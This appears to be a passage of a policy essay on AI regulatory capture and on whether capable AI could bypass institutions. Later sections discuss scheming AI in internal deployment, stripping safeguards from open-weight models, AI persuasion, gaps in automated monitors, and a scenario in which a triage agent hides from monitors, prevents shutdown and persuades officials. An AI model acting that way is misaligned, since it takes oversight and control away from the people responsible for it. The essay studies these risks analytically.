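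In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet agreed. The Federal Trade Commission has separately proposed a policy statement that existing federal rules override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's original Act. EPIC disputes that the commission has this authority.

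In less than 18 months, the leading proposal in Congress went from a ten-year moratorium to a federal minimum. If the industry had strongly captured Congress, the proposals would probably have moved the other way.

### Bills that would limit liability

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect frontier AI developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, even if a developer's model helped someone build a biological weapon. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), the protection would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backs the bill and Anthropic opposes it.

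A developer that met these conditions could therefore be sued over an accident that killed 99 people but not over one that killed 100. This is nearly the opposite of Weil's plan to charge companies for catastrophic risks. A supporter of the exemption could reply that no company could pay for such a disaster, so published safety reports are worth more than damages that nobody could collect. That reply is weak for the largest developers, which could pay for many accidents above the threshold.

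OpenAI's support for the bill shows intent and action. The bill would also move the law away from compensating injured people, an interest that is fairly easy to identify. But a bill can't count as a captured law until legislators pass it. This one had a Democratic sponsor and, according to PPC Land, was still in a Senate committee in April 2026.

In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House proposed a different shield for developers. It asked Congress to stop states from penalising them when other people use their models to break the law. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the technology industry praised the framework. But Republicans disagreed about liability, and a draft law that Senator Marsha Blackburn had released two days earlier conflicted with the framework on this point, according to National Law Review's *The White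 House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026).

### Election spending and private lobbying

Two rival networks of super PACs funded by people in AI tried to influence the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

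NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, spent over $63 million. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won and two were in races still undecided. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. The difference in win rates is a poor measure of the groups' influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races.

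The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the state's law on frontier developers, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Although Public First outspent Leading the Future, Bores lost, and many people blamed technology money. The defeat also mobilised Leading the Future's opponents. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped plans to give the group another $25 million.

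The main failure for AI super PACs in November was in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a state Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to a Democrat who campaigned on technology issues, as Democrats won both houses of Congress.

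These groups intended to influence policy, but their spending does not show that policy moved away from the public interest, and some of the politicians they helped may not support what they wanted. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Money may be more effective at blocking laws than at passing them, since opponents have to win only once, in the House, in the Senate or with the president. When an industry blocks regulation entirely, there is no law to examine for signs of capture.

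Private lobbying may have achieved more than election spending. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, accounted for 225,000 of them.

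This is a stronger case for capture than the election spending. The stated public purpose of export controls is national security, and the government loosened them after the company asked. But the timing doesn't prove lobbying caused the decision, and officials may have believed the sales served American interests. The gain also looks insecure. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China, and the leaders of both parties in the House support new restrictions.

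### Rules that companies support

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the Illinois bill, but both have reportedly backed two California bills on outside checks on AI. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models. Early versions gave certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

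Support from the regulated companies is only part of what is needed to show capture. Certification could add checks that California lacks, in which case the companies' support would be honest agreement with a useful law. But if developers can choose and pay their certifiers, lenient certifiers will attract more business, and developers would get legal protection for passing a check that means little. A register that exposes bad auditors would reduce that risk.

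*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar exchange of certification for legal protection, partly because a central government regulator would be prone to capture. It warns that AI companies might capture such a regulator, but so might doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who may want rules that protect their jobs or profits from AI. A regulator that served these groups could constrain AI too much, and patients, for example, might wait years for a useful triage agent.

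In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. It relaxed no existing rule, so it isn't evidence of a shift away from the public interest. The accord would be closer to capture if the companies had offered these promises to avoid binding rules and Congress then accepted them as a substitute.

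### Governments with their own reasons

A government can weaken constraints on AI without pressure from the industry. In his executive order, Trump describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. The Justice Department made a similar argument in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI. According to Down To Earth's *Is all fair and legal in the AI world?*, the department told the court on 1 September that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, and that a contrary view would harm American competitiveness and compromise national security.

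Governments may also favor lighter AI regulation because they want economic growth. The CCIA estimates that preempting state laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The figure depends on the association's own assumptions, but the prospect of more revenue would appeal to any finance ministry. European governments also had economic reasons to postpone the AI Act's duties. And when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use, the government was pressing a company to permit more, the reverse of the industry influence over government that Stigler described.

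Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research and stricter ethics rules. These measures could help officials who rely too heavily on companies for information, but they would do little to restrain a president who understands the risks and wants faster adoption anyway. Voters, judges and state governments would have to do that.

Industry capture and competition with rival countries can be hard to separate. A company that wants less regulation has an incentive to tell officials that regulation will help China, and the officials may come to believe it. If a badly tested triage agent ranks a patient too low, the harm to the patient is the same whether the government relaxed the rules to please a vendor or to outpace a rival country.

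### Interests that conflict

Stigler's theory can also explain why AI companies lose. Copyright holders and trial lawyers are small, organised groups with a lot of money at stake, so they can fight AI companies on fairly equal terms. Down To Earth counts about 200 American lawsuits against AI companies, more than half of them over copyright. State officials also defend their own powers, and Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that 26 attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders in September to oppose preemption. In Utah, the Republican who wrote the bill that the White House opposed later unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the vote.

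But this kind of protection depends on who is organised. Publishers have lawyers and a trade press, while people wrongly rejected by hiring software may never learn that they have anything in common. Conflict between powerful interests can therefore constrain AI heavily when it copies books but only lightly when it screens job applicants.

Rivalry within the industry also helps limit capture. Anthropic opposed the liability shield that OpenAI wanted, and Amodei helped fund the main opponent of Brockman's super PAC. Companies may sometimes ask for binding rules in order to burden their competitors. The FRONTIER Act would not keep out most small firms, because it covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it might still burden a new developer of large models more than Anthropic or OpenAI.

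Juries are harder to lobby than agencies. Jurors serve for one case, so a company can't offer them a career or fund their next campaign, and contacting them privately about the case can be a crime. The jurors who found against Meta and Google in March 2026 didn't depend on either company's expertise for their future work. But legislators decide which claims juries may hear. If Illinois passed its liability shield, a jury could find a developer careless and still be unable to award damages for a disaster.

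### Whether one law can close several channels

Having several channels makes capture harder if an industry has to capture each one separately. Suppose it had a 50% chance of capturing each of the five channels, and success in one didn't affect the others. Its chance of capturing all five would be only about 3%. If there were also a 20% chance that a single federal law would disable them all, the chance of losing every channel would rise to about 22%. These numbers are invented, but they show why preemption worries people who rely on having many channels for protection.

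No current proposal goes that far. The table shows how the White House framework and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would affect the main state powers. Its description of the White House framework is based on CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* and the law firm Proskauer.

| State power | White House framework, March 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
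| Rules for AI developers | Ends | Ends for new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Rules for those who use AI | Ends where the activity would be legal without AI | Stays |
| Penalties for developers when others misuse their models | Ends | Stays under general law |
| General laws, such as those against fraud | Stays | Stays |
| The state's own purchases and use of AI | Stays | Stays |

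The framework would restrict both policy and liability, while the FRONTIER Act mainly affects policy. Neither would stop a city from refusing to buy a triage agent or a newspaper from investigating one. But the channels depend on each other for information. Incident reports and audits can supply evidence for lawsuits, and purchasing offices can use them to compare suppliers. If Congress ended the states' power to require these reports and audits without creating equally strong federal duties, it would weaken channels the law doesn't mention.

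Floor preemption would avoid most of that loss, although courts would have to decide which state laws count as stricter. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trahan's version would therefore need at least four Republican votes, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

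## The objection that capability gains bypass institutions

Even if Trahan finds her four Republican votes and the states keep their stricter AI laws, those laws would work only by changing people's decisions, such as whether a developer files a report or a hospital board approves a triage agent. Some critics think that sufficiently capable AI will have large effects whatever these people decide. They deny the first two premises of the argument from slow adoption, which are that AI's effects arise mainly from deployment and that serious deployment requires someone's decision. In their view, a capable enough system could affect society without any gatekeeper choosing to use it, or it could change the gatekeepers until they stopped refusing.

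Capability gains could bypass institutions in several ways. Developers can use their best systems privately, and criminals can download models that other developers have published. Organisations that refuse AI may lose to competitors that adopt it. Over time, society could come to depend on AI so heavily that institutions had less reason to serve people.

### Models that never leave the company

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, and to keep some private for as long as they are in use. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers, so the companies have a strong incentive to automate their work. A company that succeeds can use its better model to get further ahead, and it may release less to keep competitors from learning what it can do.

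No outside party controls whether a company uses an AI system internally, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system. When a public chatbot misbehaves, users complain and the company often improves it, but internal use produces no such public feedback.

Stix and colleagues describe two dangers. The first is that a company might unknowingly use a "scheming" AI, one that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, to help build the next model. The second is that private systems might give a company so much economic power that an elected government could no longer control it.

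Existing law may cover more internal use than it seems to. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, a court could read "deploy" to include internal use, and some mention internal use explicitly. Regulators in other industries oversee research on dangerous pathogens and new chemicals, which provides a precedent. Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies test for scheming before internal use, restrict who can use the most advanced systems, and share safety information with selected government agencies. A legislature could make these steps compulsory, which would be safer than relying on a company to restrict a system that gives it an advantage.

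### How much AI has sped up AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on their internal use of AI in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

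Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how much work AI does rather than how quickly the models improve. Better evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* gives the main estimate, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.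 METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check much of the best available study of internal deployment.

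The acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, because people still have to do essential parts of the work. METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up part of a process leaves the rest as the limit. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

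1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of 52% of the work and the rest continued at its old speed, the whole job would go 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did that 52% instantly, the job would go only about 2.1 times as fast. Larger gains would require AI to take over more of the remaining work. This is only an illustration, since people often misjudge their own productivity and model quality needn't improve in proportion to the work done.

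The remaining human work may not hold back progress for long, since METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a pessimistic commentator on AI, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic promised to publish an assessment, but it is judging itself against a policy it wrote.

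CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that evidence depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Such a duty would give outsiders a warning but no power to stop the work.

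### Models anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, after which the largest version refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.

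A fraudster who runs such a model at home has no supplier that could close his account. Police can still arrest him, but they have to find him first. The hospital, by contrast, owes its patients the same care whether it buys a triage agent or downloads one. Open weights therefore weaken control mainly over people whom institutions already struggle to supervise. The largest models need expensive servers, which many users rent, so cloud companies could deny access to some of those users.

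In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to keep powerful models out of people's hands. They argue that determined attackers can train their own models, while defenders would lose a useful tool. Google, for example, has used language models to help find flaws in widely used open-source software. They prefer defences outside the model, such as email filters and controls on dangerous materials.

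These defences work best where an attacker must pass through a point that someone controls. A laboratory supplier can screen an order for dangerous genetic material whichever AI model the customer used. But finding a flaw in hospital software doesn't protect a hospital that takes six months to install the fix. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk, and missing one dangerous order could do far more harm than missing one fraudulent email.

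### When refusing AI costs too much

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition will push companies to give AI more authority than they would otherwise choose. Suppose two companies sell insurance assessments for $50 each, and each assessment costs them $40 in AI and other expenses. If one company also pays a person $20 to check each assessment, it loses $10 on every sale while its competitor makes $10. It must then drop the checks or persuade customers to pay more for them.

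A law that required both companies to check their assessments would remove the careful company's disadvantage. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that companies in meatpacking, mining and steamboat transport also once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. This is a good answer for insurers and hospitals that a single government can regulate.

The essay's argument is less convincing for competition between countries. It holds that unsafe AI usually harms people in the country that adopts it, so governments have little reason to race. It compares AI with nuclear power, which produced no arms race, rather than with nuclear weapons. But a more capable model can give a country or company an advantage abroad even if nobody deploys it carelessly at home. The essay focuses more on races to adopt AI than on races to develop it.

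AI developers say that competition makes it hard to slow down alone. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would only change who led, and proposes a pause that several laboratories in different countries could verify. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Liability would do little to slow such a race. Weil notes that a developer that publishes its methods may help competitors catch up and so push the leaders to take more risks, but the link to any eventual injury is too remote for a lawsuit.

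Even within one company, people can work around a restriction by shifting resources. In August 2026, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure systems. In the following week, across the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%, even though the restriction worked as intended for Astra.

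### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower way for people to lose control, which requires neither a secret system nor a sudden jump in capability. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because none of them could function without human labour and thought.
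3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes losses elsewhere more likely, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If people lose enough influence across all these areas, they could permanently lose the ability to command resources, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

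In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government therefore needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, and companies need them as staff and customers. If a government raised most of its money by taxing AI profits, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and a strike would no longer threaten it. Courts and regulators could remain open, but officials would have less reason to use them on people's behalf.

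People might not notice their share of economic power shrinking if welfare payments or investments were making them richer, because rising national income would hide the loss. Public scrutiny usually depends on a reportable event, such as a death or a break-in, and a gradual loss of influence might not produce one.

One objection to the argument, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises against gradual scenarios, is that it assumes AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. The objection is fair because developing AI requires chips, electricity and stable government, which a society in serious disorder might not provide.

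The third step is also open to doubt. Pensioners earn little from work, yet politicians court their votes, so political power doesn't depend only on labour. Countries that depend on oil revenue may be a closer comparison, because pensioners live among workers whom the government still needs. Many of these countries have unaccountable governments, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can survive if they are in place before a government stops depending on its citizens' work.

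Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to change rather than disappear, with more people specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They think poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable, so companies will want to keep people involved. They take the risks of inequality and concentrated power seriously but doubt that these would threaten humanity's survival. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that AI may work too quickly and on too large a scale for people to supervise it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

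### Whether AI can persuade the gatekeepers

An AI system wouldn't need to evade a hospital board if it could persuade the board to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They criticised earlier persuasion tests because participants lost little or nothing by changing their minds. In one test, the most anyone gave up was a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

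Later evidence has weakened their position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Additional training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

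A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The donation result is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to dismiss, because it involved trained competitors and a real cost. Still, people often give to charity willingly, so a donation may not count as acting against one's own interests. An official also has more protection than someone in an experiment. FDA reviewers can take weeks, ask for data and consult colleagues who never spoke to the AI. That protection would weaken if the reviewers and their colleagues all relied on the same model for advice.

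### Trial periods, physical limits and AI monitors

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to earn trust in minor roles first, but a deceptive system could earn that trust by behaving well until it had more power. They regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to look for signs of it. But AI companies may not always start with minor roles, since a company that uses its newest model to help build the next one is testing that model in one of the company's most consequential jobs.

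Physical limits offer more protection in some fields than others. A model can propose a drug in minutes, but researchers still have to find patients and wait to see whether they recover. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, societies restrict experiments on people and probably won't allow AI developers to scale them up quickly. Training AI also takes computing power, which OpenAI says may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Persuasion and hacking face fewer physical obstacles, because both can happen entirely through computers.

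AI can also help people supervise other AI. Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A monitoring system checked every action before an agent carried it out. It reviewed more than a billion decisions that month, more than any human team could have checked, and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000.

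However, a separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and only about 50 of those reached a person. Human review therefore depends on the automated monitors' accuracy, and a dangerous action they misclassified would probably never reach a person. Anthropic controls both the agents and the monitors, so the system strengthens the company's oversight more than a regulator's.

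### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The five agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone develops "strong AGI", roughly AI that can match people across intellectual work. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future.

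The two sides agreed more on policy than their earlier writing suggested. Both thought that aligning AI with human intentions was an unsolved problem, and both opposed letting AI control critical systems. They supported audits, transparency and more government expertise. They also agreed that a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improved itself inside a company, would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

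They still disagree about whether strong AGI is likely to arrive soon and how quickly it would change the world. METR's findings favour *AI 2027*, which predicts that AI research will speed itself up. But the findings come from one company and don't show that faster research leads to faster change elsewhere.

### Raising capability while institutions stay the same

A thought experiment can show where the channels would fail. Suppose the law, public budgets and the number of officials stay as they are while the hospital's triage agent becomes more capable in five steps:

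1. It advises nurses, who make the decisions.
2. It runs the queue itself, and nurses can tell when it makes a mistake.
3. It outperforms the nurses, who can no longer judge its decisions or manage the queue without it.
4. It can carry out long projects on computers whose owners never agreed to use it, and copies run outside the hospital.
5. It can hide its actions from monitors, prevent people from switching it off, and persuade officials more effectively than their own advisers can.

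All five channels can work at the first two steps, provided that the hospital keeps records. After that, they fail at different points.

| Channel | Step at which it stops working | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 3 | The hospital can't manage without the agent, so its threat to cancel the contract is empty |
| Liability | 4 | Victims can't trace the harm to anyone, or the responsible party can't pay |
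| Policy | 4 for product approval, 5 for other rules | Copies run without approval, and later the agent misleads or persuades the officials who enforce the rules |
| Courts | 5 | A judge can order a person to switch the agent off, but nobody can do it |
| Public scrutiny | 5 | Outsiders can't find out what the agent did |

Some channels still work at step 3 because they don't require anyone to understand the agent. A regulator or journalist can compare death rates at hospitals that use it and hospitals that don't. Negligence claims become harder to prove because nobody can say what a careful hospital should have done, but strict liability requires only proof that the agent caused the harm.

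Real systems don't have to go through these steps in order. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had some of the abilities in step 4, even though OpenAI's researchers were still intervening in most of the half-day tasks their agents completed. An institution that waited until AI outperformed its own staff to prepare for break-ins would have been too late.

Institutions can also change. Governments could require insurance well before step 4, or require approval before a company trains a system with those abilities. The hospital could also delay its loss of control at step 3. If its nurses ran the queue without the agent for one shift a month, they would keep some of their skill and the hospital could still credibly threaten to cancel, though patients might wait longer during those shifts.
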